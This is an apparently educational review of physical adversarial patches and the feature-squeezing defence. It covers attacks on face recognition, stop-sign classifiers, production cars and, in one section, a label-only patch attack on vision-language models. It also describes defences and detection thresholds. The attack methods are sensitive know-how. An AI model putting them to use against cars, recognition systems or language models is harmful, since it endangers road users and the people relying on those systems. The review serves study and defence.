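Brown and colleagues printed a toaster patch on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table with a banana and a notebook. VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five networks they used to compute the patch. They published the result as a pair of photographs and a video, but gave no success rate for printed patches. They advised readers who wanted to print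 their own copy to keep it within 20° of upright.

They also disguised patches as harmless images. One way to do this is to limit the patch's L∞ distance from a chosen starting image, so that no pixel changes much. They tested a patch shaped like a peace sign and penalised its L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern. It kept much of the undisguised patch's ability to fool the networks.

The printed patch was less effective against Demitasse, a third-party phone app for recognising images. It had some effect, but only when it filled more of the picture than in the banana photograph. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because they had not accounted for printer colours. They may be right, but the app also ran a model they had not trained the patch on, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

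### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues had already shown that a pattern printed on eyeglass frames could fool a face-recognition network. Three of them wore the frames. The wearer's aim is either "dodging", an untargeted attack in which the network identifies them as any other person, or "impersonation", a targeted attack in which it identifies them as one particular person.

For these tests they adapted a 39-layer network to recognise a small set of people, including the wearers. One version could identify ten people and another 143, with accuracies of 97.43% and 96.75% on ordinary photographs. The attackers had full access to both versions.

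All three wearers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation varied more. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and a woman passed for a man in 88%, but the third wearer passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. Sharif and colleagues picked the targets at random, and it is hard to tell from three wearers why one pairing was so much harder than the others. They also made each pair of frames for one wearer's face, and Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that pose, distance and lighting varied little during the tests.

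Later attacks on face recognition account for more variation. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes one that models colour errors, the bending of a sticker on skin and changes in lighting. The survey also reports physical tests in which attackers got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. Impersonation still fails fairly often. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a study of glasses designed with generative networks, in which the recogniser classified the wearer as the target in 67.58% of video frames on average.

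### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because a car's camera sees them from constantly changing positions. They attacked two of their own classifiers. One was trained on 17 common types of US sign and had 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. Both attacks aimed to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

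In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60°. In the drive-by test, they filmed it with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. They then classified every tenth frame. They counted an image only if the classifier recognised an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

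| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.67% | not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These are targeted success rates. Four of the five failures with the graffiti stickers came at 5 feet, the closest distance, so a nearer camera did not always help the attacker.

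The success rates also depended partly on careful cropping. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign from each picture by hand to match their training pictures. When they used partly random crops instead, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the other. The stickers still caused some error in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which could be just as dangerous on a road.

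The method also worked on objects other than signs. A single sticker on a microwave oven made Inception v3 classify the oven as "phone" from nine of ten positions. Stickers on a coffee mug made the model classify the mug as "cash machine" from ten of fourteen positions and misclassify it in other ways from the remaining four.

A moving car has no one to crop its pictures by hand, so it needs a detector, a program that finds objects in the whole scene and labels them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes that finding as part of a wider dispute over whether attacks that work digitally can work physically. After the 2017 paper, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their stickers did fool a detector. By then the disagreement was about particular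 systems, and it remained so when researchers began testing production cars.

### Transfer from a substitute model

In the tests with glasses and road signs, the attacker was assumed to know the model's parameters (a white-box attack). An attacker who doesn't know them can make a patch using a substitute model and then use it against the target, as Brown and colleagues did in their black-box test.

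Liu and colleagues measured how much of a patch's effect remains when a patch made for a substitute network is used against other networks. Their substitute was a ResNet-152 trained on 200 kinds of groceries. The patch covered about 0.4% of each image and reduced the substitute's accuracy to 5.42%. They then pasted the same patch into images for three other networks and compared it with a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

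| Network attacked | 2020 patch | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 22.24% | 56.19% |
| AlexNet | 31.68% | 51.11% |
| VGG-16 | 73.72% | 73.82% |

The new patch did the most damage to ResNet-101, a smaller network of the same design as the substitute. On VGG-16, it had almost no advantage over the older method. This fits a finding from *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, that knowing the network's architecture helps significantly more in black-box attacks than knowing its training data.

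Liu and colleagues also tested printed patches on the product recognition systems of Taobao and JD, two large Chinese shopping platforms. They took 80 pictures of four products, from five angles and four distances up to one metre. Taobao recognised the product in all of them and JD in 95%. With a patch on the product, accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD.

This is better evidence than the phone app provided, since the attack worked on two commercial services whose models Liu and colleagues had never seen. But they were only trying to cause an error of any kind, and the services still classified more than half the pictures correctly. They also didn't test a plain white sticker for comparison, though they used one in their digital tests, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from covering part of the packaging.

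### Searching by queries

An attacker who can send many images to the target does not need a substitute model. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can try small changes to an image and keep those that lower the probability of the correct class. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called SimBA. At each step, it picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, and tries a step of size ε up or down. After T steps, the L2 distance from the original is at most ε√T, or about 6.3 for a thousand steps of 0.2. Restricting the choice to pixels in one region would turn this into a patch attack.

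The search is harder when the system returns only a label. Most small changes to the patch leave the label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) applies the label-only setting to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about an image. Its method, HardPatch, divides the image into 49 cells, blanks out each in turn and measures how much the model's answer changes. It then adds noise to the most sensitive cell and tries random adjustments, using those that bring the answer closer to the attacker's chosen text. If that is not enough, it moves on to the next cell, up to four in total.

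Ai and colleagues compared this with attackers who see more.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | all parameters | 0.91 | 10 |
| NES, a search using scores | output scores | 0.72 | over 1,000 |
| Noise over the whole image | final answer only | 0.69 | 300 |
| HardPatch | final answer only | 0.81 | 150 |

On these figures, HardPatch beats a score-based search while using less information and far fewer queries. However, the query count is hard to reconcile with the method. Ranking the cells takes 49 queries, and the stated settings then require 100 rounds of 200 random adjustments on each cell. That is 20,000 queries before the attack checks whether the first cell was enough.

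Most of the paper's other results are similarity scores, which measure how close the model's text came to the target text, not how often the attack succeeded. HardPatch's average scores were 0.759 on GPT-4v, a 2023 model, and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, a 2024 model. Both are below 0.8, HardPatch's own threshold for a successful targeted attack. In the main experiments, on four open models with the target "Unknown", answers to unaltered images already scored between 0.37 and 0.52.

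Both the optimised noise and the choice of cells affected the results, though. Blanking out the cells without optimising any noise gave BLIP-2, one of the open models, a score of 0.463, against 0.841 for the full attack. When Ai and colleagues took the cells in random order, BLIP-2's score on one classification task fell from 0.862 to 0.714.

The patches described so far can change pixel values by any amount, but in most experiments HardPatch could change them by at most 16/255. Its four cells also need not touch. A text answer gives the attacker more information than a classifier's label, because the answer can drift gradually towards the target and the attacker can measure each small shift, while a label stays the same until it suddenly changes. Ai and colleagues tested the attack only on digital images and named lighting, camera angle and sensor noise as open problems.

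### Tests on production cars

The most systematic tests of products in everyday use are on traffic-sign recognition in cars. These systems use detectors, but none of the works discussed here reports comparable measurements for plain classifiers.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested three published attacks on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks, which include Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, hide a sign from the car. The researchers rebuilt each attack and computed it on two substitute detectors. They had 30 combinations to test, counting the stop signs and speed limit signs that the different cars could read. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine and at 5 miles per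 hour.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between research models. One of the three methods had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a single success is enough to make the car detect a false sign.

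Suppose an attack that hides a sign works on 90% of frames, and the car has ten independent chances to read the sign. The sign stays hidden through all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whereas a false sign with the same success rate per frame is almost certain to appear at least once. Real frames are not independent, but Wang and colleagues calculated that the success rates of some published hiding attacks would fall from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less once memory was taken into account, even if the attacker had white-box access.

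Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted every attack, while two attacks fooled one of the three cars with it. Many of the failures are probably due to differences between the substitute detectors and the cars' own models.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had much more success with false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, they used an image generator to make pictures that a car detects as a traffic sign but that look to people like a logo or street art. They drove two production cars past the printed pictures, ten times for each arrangement. A 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. In a survey, 21% of people thought there was a real sign in pictures made by this method, compared with 90% for pictures of an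 actual sign.

The two studies are compatible, because Ma and colleagues tried to make false signs appear, which is easier than hiding real ones from a car that remembers the signs it has detected. Their generated pictures were also better than older patterns at fooling detectors they had not been designed against. For comparison, they tested an earlier method that optimises individual pixels, one of the three that Wang and colleagues had used to hide signs. Its false stop sign fooled the detector used to compute it 98.6% of the time, but fooled most of seven others less than 5% of the time. The generated pictures averaged 82.7% across all eight. The failure of the older attacks is therefore little evidence that a car would resist newer ones.

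Making a car display a false sign on its dashboard does not show that it would manoeuvre dangerously. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs and the older methods never did. They attributed the difference mainly to detection range, because a shorter range leaves the car less time to react. In a separate outdoor comparison, the detector recognised their picture from up to 30 metres away and the older pattern only from about 15.

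*AdROD* (2026) describes an outdoor test from August 2026 in which range was also a limit. A camera approached a stop sign from 20 metres, and a printed patch attached to the sign had no effect while the camera was still distant. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore patches on their T-shirts that were meant to look like stop signs to a car. In several tests the recognition model often mistook the pedestrians for stop signs, but the car drove on anyway, for reasons that are still unknown.

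## How feature squeezing reduces the precision of an image

A defender can process an image before it reaches the classifier, even if an attacker controls part of what the camera sees. Feature squeezing uses this step to discard detail. Xu and colleagues presented the method in 2018 at NDSS, a computer security conference. It leaves the network unchanged, so it needs no retraining and takes little more computation than a simple image filter.

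### Merging many inputs into one

Image files can hold far more detail than a classifier needs. People can read a handwritten digit in black and white, yet MNIST stores each pixel as one of 256 shades of grey. The extra detail gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. Xu and colleagues proposed removing it with a squeezer, an operation that turns many images into the same one. If an ordinary image and its adversarial version become identical after squeezing, the classifier will classify both the same way.

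Reducing a grey pixel from 8 bits to 1 leaves two possible values instead of 256. A colour pixel has three such values, and reducing each to 1 bit leaves eight possible colours instead of about 16.8 million.

These counts are weak evidence that the defence works. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels still has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, far more than an attacker could exhaust. The defence works only if squeezing turns the attacker's image into one that the network classifies correctly.

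The images that remain are not necessarily harder to attack, either. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied JPEG compression, which also discards detail. With an FGSM budget of 0.02, a ResNet-18 classified 42.1% of attacked CIFAR-100 images correctly, but only 38.2% if the images had been compressed before the attack. Compressing images after an FGSM attack instead raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%. (The paper also reports a much larger loss from compressing first, but its figures for different budgets suggest that this comparison mixes two budgets.) JPEG discards different information from the squeezers below, so the squeezers' effects may differ in size.

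### Rounding the colours

The simplest squeezer rounds each value x, on the 0-to-1 scale, to i bits:

squeezed x = round( x · (2^i − 1) ) / (2^i − 1)

Multiplying stretches the range so that the permitted levels fall on whole numbers, and dividing returns the result to the original scale, which is the one used for the network's input. In a colour image, the formula applies to red, green and blue separately.

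At 4 bits, feature squeezing rounds each value to the nearest of 16 levels, which on the 0-to-255 scale are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. The value 136 is already a level. An attacker who raises it by 8 gets 144, which rounds back to 136, so the change disappears. The value 140 also rounds to 136, but raising it by 8 gives 148, which rounds to 153, so rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 17.

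| Bits | Original value | Rounds to | Altered value | Rounds to | Change before rounding | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 136 | 136 | 144 | 136 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 140 | 136 | 148 | 153 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 144 | 136 | 145 | 153 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 127 | 123.4 | 128 | 131.6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 127 | 0 | 128 | 255 | 1 | 255 |

The 16 values that are already levels are still squeezed to the same level after a change of 8 in either direction, but an attacker can move any of the other 240 to a different level by choosing whether to add or subtract 8.

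Rounding does not necessarily shrink small changes on average. Suppose the attacker raises many pixels by 8 and their original values lie evenly between the 4-bit levels. Out of every 17 pixels, nine stay at the same level after rounding and eight move up by 17. The average change is 8 × 17 / 17 = 8, the same as before rounding. The L2 distance grows by almost half because it gives more weight to large changes. If the attacker raises the pixels by 1 instead, the L2 distance roughly quadruples. In the linear model from the first section, the attack would raise the score by about as much after rounding as before.

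The argument fails when pixel values are not spread evenly between the levels. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, far from the cutoff for 1-bit rounding, so rounding removes moderate changes to them.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) compared the outputs of a network's first convolutional layer for 128 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions. Rounding these outputs to 3 bits made the two sets more alike when the attack's budget was small, but less alike when the budget exceeded about 3 on the 0-to-255 scale. Lin and colleagues thought that rounding the input image works better because the changes there are still small. Whether those changes are small enough for rounding to remove depends on the number of bits. With the 5-bit rounding they used for feature squeezing, the levels are about 8 apart, the same as the attack budget in many of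 their tests.

Adding random noise before rounding makes the borders between levels less sharp. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) gives an example with noise of up to 8 in either direction. A pixel near a border may then round up or down, and changing its value by 1 changes only the probability of each result. Without the noise, the rounding error depends on the brightness of the surrounding area and forms patterns, so it resembles an adversarial change more than random noise does.

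Attackers already have to round pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) describes an attack that searches for a small L2 change in a series of steps. On ImageNet, the average L2 distance was 1.44 when the attack rounded only at the end of 20 steps, and 0.41 when it rounded after every step, so that later steps could compensate for the rounding. Both versions always succeeded.

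### Median filters

A median filter changes each pixel based on its neighbours, whereas rounding treats each pixel separately. The filter slides a small window over the image, sorts the values inside it and replaces one pixel with the middle value. Xu and colleagues used mirrored pixels to fill any part of the window that extended past the edge of the image.

A 3×3 window contains nine values, so the median is the fifth in order. If the original values in a window are all about 0.2 and the attacker sets four of them to 1, the median is still about 0.2 and the attacker's values disappear. If the attacker sets five of them to 1, the median becomes 1.

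A 2×2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues' filter assigns the larger one to the window's lower-right pixel. With values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the filter returns 0.3, which removes the single bright pixel. With two bright pixels, as in 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, it returns 1.0. With two dark pixels, as in 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, it returns 0.2. This version of the filter is therefore better at removing pairs of dark pixels than pairs of bright ones.

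Median filters are a standard remedy for salt-and-pepper noise, which is scattered black and white dots, because they remove the dots while keeping the edges of objects fairly sharp. A larger window removes more dots but also more of the picture's detail, and a window as large as the image would turn almost all of it into a single colour.

### Non-local means

Non-local means averages similar areas of an image, even when they are not adjacent. For example, it can average two stretches of the same brick wall that are several pixels apart. Unwanted changes that raise pixel values in some places and lower them in others tend to cancel, while a real edge survives because it is averaged with similar edges.

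Xu and colleagues described each version with three numbers, a-b-c. The first is the width of the area to search, the second is the width of the small blocks to compare, and the third is the strength of the filter. The 11-3-4 version compares 3×3 blocks within an 11×11 pixel area at a filter strength of 4.

The strength determines how similar a block must be to count. With the usual Gaussian weighting, a block whose pixels differ from the original block by d has a weight of

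weight = e^(−d² / c²)

where c is the strength and d is a root-mean-square difference. At strength 4, a block that differs by 4 on the 0-to-255 scale has a weight of 0.37, and one that differs by 12 has a weight of about 0.0001. A stronger filter averages less similar blocks and so removes more detail. For colour images, the software that Xu and colleagues used smooths lightness and colour separately.

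### Accuracy under static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the squeezers on a seven-layer convolutional network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. MobileNet is a small network designed for phones. For each dataset, they ran static attacks on the first 100 images that the network classified correctly.

Xu and colleagues used up to eleven attacks. Three were untargeted, namely FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the borders between classes as flat and steps towards the nearest one. The other eight came from four targeted methods, the three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA, each aimed once at the next class in the list and once at the class with the lowest predicted probability. JSMA is an L0 attack that strongly changes the pixels with the most influence on the target class. DeepFool produced unrecognisable digits on MNIST, and JSMA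 needed too much memory on ImageNet, so they left out those combinations.

The table shows the percentage of images that the networks classified correctly. "CW" stands for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which here targets the next class. The last column covers ordinary test images, including ones the networks misclassify even without an attack, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Images | Squeezer | BIM | CW L∞ | CW L2 | CW L0 | No attack |
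|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.43 |
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 87 | 100 | 83 | 0 | 99.33 |
| MNIST | 2×2 median | 16 | 70 | 51 | 39 | 99.28 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 14 | 43 | 51 | 67 | 98.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit rounding | 29 | 69 | 84 | 7 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 56 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 89.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | non-local means, 11-3-4 | 46 | 80 | 84 | 11 | 91.18 |
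| ImageNet | none | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 69.70 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding | 0 | 33 | 68 | 7 | 69.40 |
| ImageNet | 4-bit rounding | 4 | 66 | 84 | 38 | 68.00 |
| ImageNet | 2×2 median | 28 | 75 | 81 | 85 | 65.40 |
| ImageNet | 3×3 median | 41 | 73 | 77 | 81 | 62.10 |
| ImageNet | non-local means, 11-3-4 | 25 | 77 | 87 | 43 | 65.40 |

The best squeezer depends on the images. Averaged over all the attacks, 1-bit rounding did best on MNIST, with 62.7% correct. The 2×2 median filter did best on the colour images, with 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.1% on ImageNet, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 69.7% to 65.4%.

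### Why the type of change matters

The MNIST results follow from how rounding works. With a cutoff of 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot alter the rounded value of a pixel that was originally below 0.2 or above 0.8, and most pixels in a handwritten digit are in one of those ranges. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack changed values by about 0.25 at most, so 1-bit rounding undid it on all 100 images. The L0 version changed less than 5% of the pixels, but by almost the full range from black to white. Rounding could not reverse changes that large, so accuracy stayed at 0%.

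Median filters are better suited to L0 attacks because the altered pixels resemble salt-and-pepper noise. On ImageNet, the 2×2 filter raised accuracy on the L0 examples from 0% to 85%. Non-local means did much worse against this attack. An isolated bright pixel makes its block unlike the others nearby, so the filter has few similar blocks to average it with.

The other results on colour images are harder to explain. Rounding to 4 bits restored only 4% of the ImageNet images altered by BIM, even though BIM's changes of about 1/255 are far smaller than the 17/255 between 4-bit levels. If rounding simply erased small changes, BIM should have been one of the easiest attacks to undo. The same rounding restored 66% of the images altered by the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, whose changes had almost the same average L2 size (1.31, compared with 1.41 for BIM). Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and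 BIM were hard to counter because they make larger changes. This could be true of FGSM, whose average L2 distance was 3.0, but BIM's changes were hardly larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

A better explanation for BIM may be that it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until it runs out of steps. On ImageNet, it left the network 99.7% confident in the wrong answer on average. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its change as small as it can, so its images tend to lie just beyond the border between two classes. Rounding to 4 bits shifts nearly every pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and this alone may be enough to push such an image back across the border.

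Results for the L0 attack also support this account. Rounding to 4 bits cannot erase the attack's changes of about 0.9, yet it restored the correct answer for 38% of the attacked ImageNet images, and for 67% when the target was the least likely class. The small shifts in all the other pixels must have caused these corrections.

The other evidence comes from a shorter paper by the same researchers, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). They ran the attacks mostly at their default settings on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the 2×2 median filter restored 93.6% of the L∞ examples, 87.9% of the L2 examples and 75.8% of the L0 examples. In the later tests, with the attacks adjusted to produce more confident wrong answers, the figures were 70%, 51% and 39%. Xu and colleagues attributed part of the filter's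 success to the attack's aim of changing the image as little as possible. Images are harder to repair when the attacker accepts larger changes.

In the shorter paper, the attacker still obtained the chosen label for fewer than 4% of CIFAR-10 images after filtering. The network classified only 67% to 70% of the images correctly, so most of the errors were other wrong labels. The filter also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images, from 78.3% to 73.0%. Accuracy on the attacked images was close to this lower figure, so squeezing had removed most of the attack's effect.

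### Rounding on a newer network

Tests on DINOv2, a vision transformer that developers use as a ready-made component for many tasks, show the same difficulty with iterative attacks. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the smallest DINOv2 model with an L∞ budget of 3/255. They used PGD and a stronger attack called SIA, which averages the gradient over randomly altered copies of the image so that the change will survive processing. They did not adapt either attack to the defence.

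They compared plain rounding with dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours not yet rounded. If a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0, its neighbours share an extra 0.3, which makes some of them more likely to round up. The average brightness of an area therefore stays close to the original even with very few levels. Printers use the same method to produce greys from black ink.

| Processing | No attack | PGD | SIA |
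|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Rounding to 2 levels | 61.86% | 59.50% | 54.65% |
| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Dithering to 3 levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |
| Dithering to 15 levels | 94.76% | 20.45% | 0.79% |

Rounding to three levels per colour channel restored most of the lost accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nine percentage points. A simple blur did better on every measure. Dithering to 15 levels, close to the 16 levels of 4-bit rounding, did almost nothing against SIA. Rounding has to be coarse to stop a strong iterative attack, and an image rounded that coarsely no longer looks much like the photographs the network was trained on.

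Researchers still use the original squeezers as a baseline, even against changes that a person can easily see. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a model that answers questions about an image with a probability, a choice, a score or a box around an object. They added misleading text or markings to the images, or rotated and distorted them. Four kinds of image processing, including a median filter and colour rounding, each stopped between 17.8% and 28.0% of previously successful attacks. The median filter stopped the most, but it also spoiled 13.9% of the boxes that Jev had placed correctly on unaltered images.

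### Squeezing with adversarial training

Squeezing changes only the input, so a defender can combine it with a defence that changes the network. The best-known defence of this kind is adversarial training, in which the network learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples. This takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

Xu and colleagues combined 1-bit rounding with two kinds of adversarial training and tested each combination on all 10,000 MNIST test images. One network was trained on FGSM examples and the other on PGD examples, following Mądry and colleagues. Both were trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

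Against FGSM at the same budget, an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding classified 93.03% of the images correctly. The network trained on FGSM examples scored 92.38% without rounding, even though it had been trained on this attack. Training on PGD examples worked better and outperformed rounding at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, but it slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered digits.

The largest difference appeared when the attack exceeded the budget used in training. At an attack budget of 0.4, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%, while rounding alone gave 87.60% and the two combined gave 94.21%. Rounding has no training budget to exceed, and a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.4 still rounds to black. At any budget above 0.5, the attacker could make that pixel round to white.

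These results depend heavily on MNIST. Colour photographs have many values near the borders between levels, and rounding them to 1 bit destroys much of the picture. The attacks were also static, meaning they were designed without taking the rounding step into account.

### Why Xu and colleagues advised against a single squeezer

A squeezer can give an attacker new opportunities. Xu and colleagues gave the example of an image that looks plain grey to a person but in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. Rounding to 1 bit turns every 0.49 black and every 0.51 white, so an attacker can hide any digit in the image. A classifier given only the rounded image would recognize the hidden digit.

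For this reason, they recommended comparing the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing, rather than using a single squeezer alone as a defence. They considered colour rounding too weak to work alone on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even against attackers who do not know about it. The grey image would probably fail the comparison, because the network receives an almost uniform picture before rounding and a clear digit afterwards.

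## How feature squeezing detects an attack

Xu and colleagues' detector classifies each picture several times, once as it arrives and once after each squeezer. An ordinary photograph should get much the same answer every time, because its main object survives squeezing. An adversarial example often relies on details that squeezing removes, so the classifier's answer tends to change. The detector doesn't need to identify the right answer. Xu and colleagues had in mind systems that can respond to a suspected attack without it, such as a drone that flies back to base or an online service that looks for the customer sending the images.

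### The detection score

The comparison uses all the class probabilities, not just the top label. For each squeezed copy, the detector takes the change in every class's probability, ignores the signs and adds the changes up. The result is the L1 distance, and the detection score is the largest one:

score = max over squeezers s of Σᵢ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(s(x))|

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class i for picture x, and s(x) is the squeezed copy of x. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the picture as adversarial.

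The cat picture from the first section can serve as an example. The numbers for its squeezed copies and for an attack meant to get the picture classified as "toaster" are made up.

| Picture | Version | Cat | Dog | Toaster | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unsqueezed | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| Ordinary | rounded colours | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | median filter | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
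| Adversarial | unsqueezed | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | |
| Adversarial | rounded colours | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | median filter | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.70 |

The ordinary picture scores 0.24 and the adversarial one 1.70, so any threshold between the two separates them. Half the score is the amount of probability that squeezing moved between classes. In the adversarial picture, squeezing moved 0.85 from "toaster" to the other two classes. The score reaches its maximum of 2 when the network is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of a different one afterwards.

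Rounding alone would have missed this attack because the distance it gave, 0.20, is smaller than the ordinary picture's score. Xu and colleagues used the maximum distance because different squeezers undo different attacks and a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. The drawback is that an ordinary picture's score comes from whichever squeezer damages the picture most.

In a real example from the slides of Xu and colleagues' conference talk, a BIM attack caused the network to label an aeroplane "truck" with 99.9% confidence. Two smoothing filters each restored the label "airplane", with 99.9% and 80.8% confidence, which puts the score at almost 2. The unaltered picture would score about 0.1. Another attack on the same picture produced the label "automobile", which one of the filters changed to "ship". The new label is also wrong, but the change can still raise the score.

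### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, at a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The defender therefore needs no adversarial examples to set it, and it does not depend on which attacks are already known. They chose to limit false alarms rather than maximize accuracy on their test images, half of which were adversarial, because real traffic is mostly harmless and they considered a detector with many false alarms useless for most security work.

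Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, state a precise version of this rule for a detector of their own, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. To get a false positive rate of α from n ordinary images, sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 450 images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 429th score. This rule keeps the average false positive rate at or below α if future ordinary images come from the same population. Yun and colleagues set a threshold on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. When the images changed severely, the old threshold could flag too many, but resetting it on the changed images brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%. A defender who installs a new camera would likewise need to reset the threshold on images from that camera.

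### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues reused the 100 adversarial examples per attack from their earlier tests and added an equal number of ordinary images. They used half of these images to set the threshold and the other half to measure the result. They tried several combinations of squeezers, and the table shows the best for each dataset. The detection rate counts only attacks that fooled the classifier.

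| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2×2 median, non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2×2 median, non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These detection rates may be slightly optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the combinations by how well they detected these same attacks. On ImageNet, the false positive rate also exceeded its 5% target. They set the detection threshold using about 450 photographs and tested it on about 450 others, so some mismatch is normal, but chance alone would not usually produce one this large.

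The MNIST threshold is about 400 times lower than the other two. The detector flags a digit if 0.15% of the probability moves between classes, but it flags a CIFAR-10 picture only if 57% moves and an ImageNet photograph only if 61% does. The MNIST threshold is lower because squeezing barely changes the network's output for ordinary digits. The digits are already almost black and white, and the network is on average more than 99% confident in its answers. For 95% of ordinary digits, 1-bit rounding produces a distance below 0.0005.

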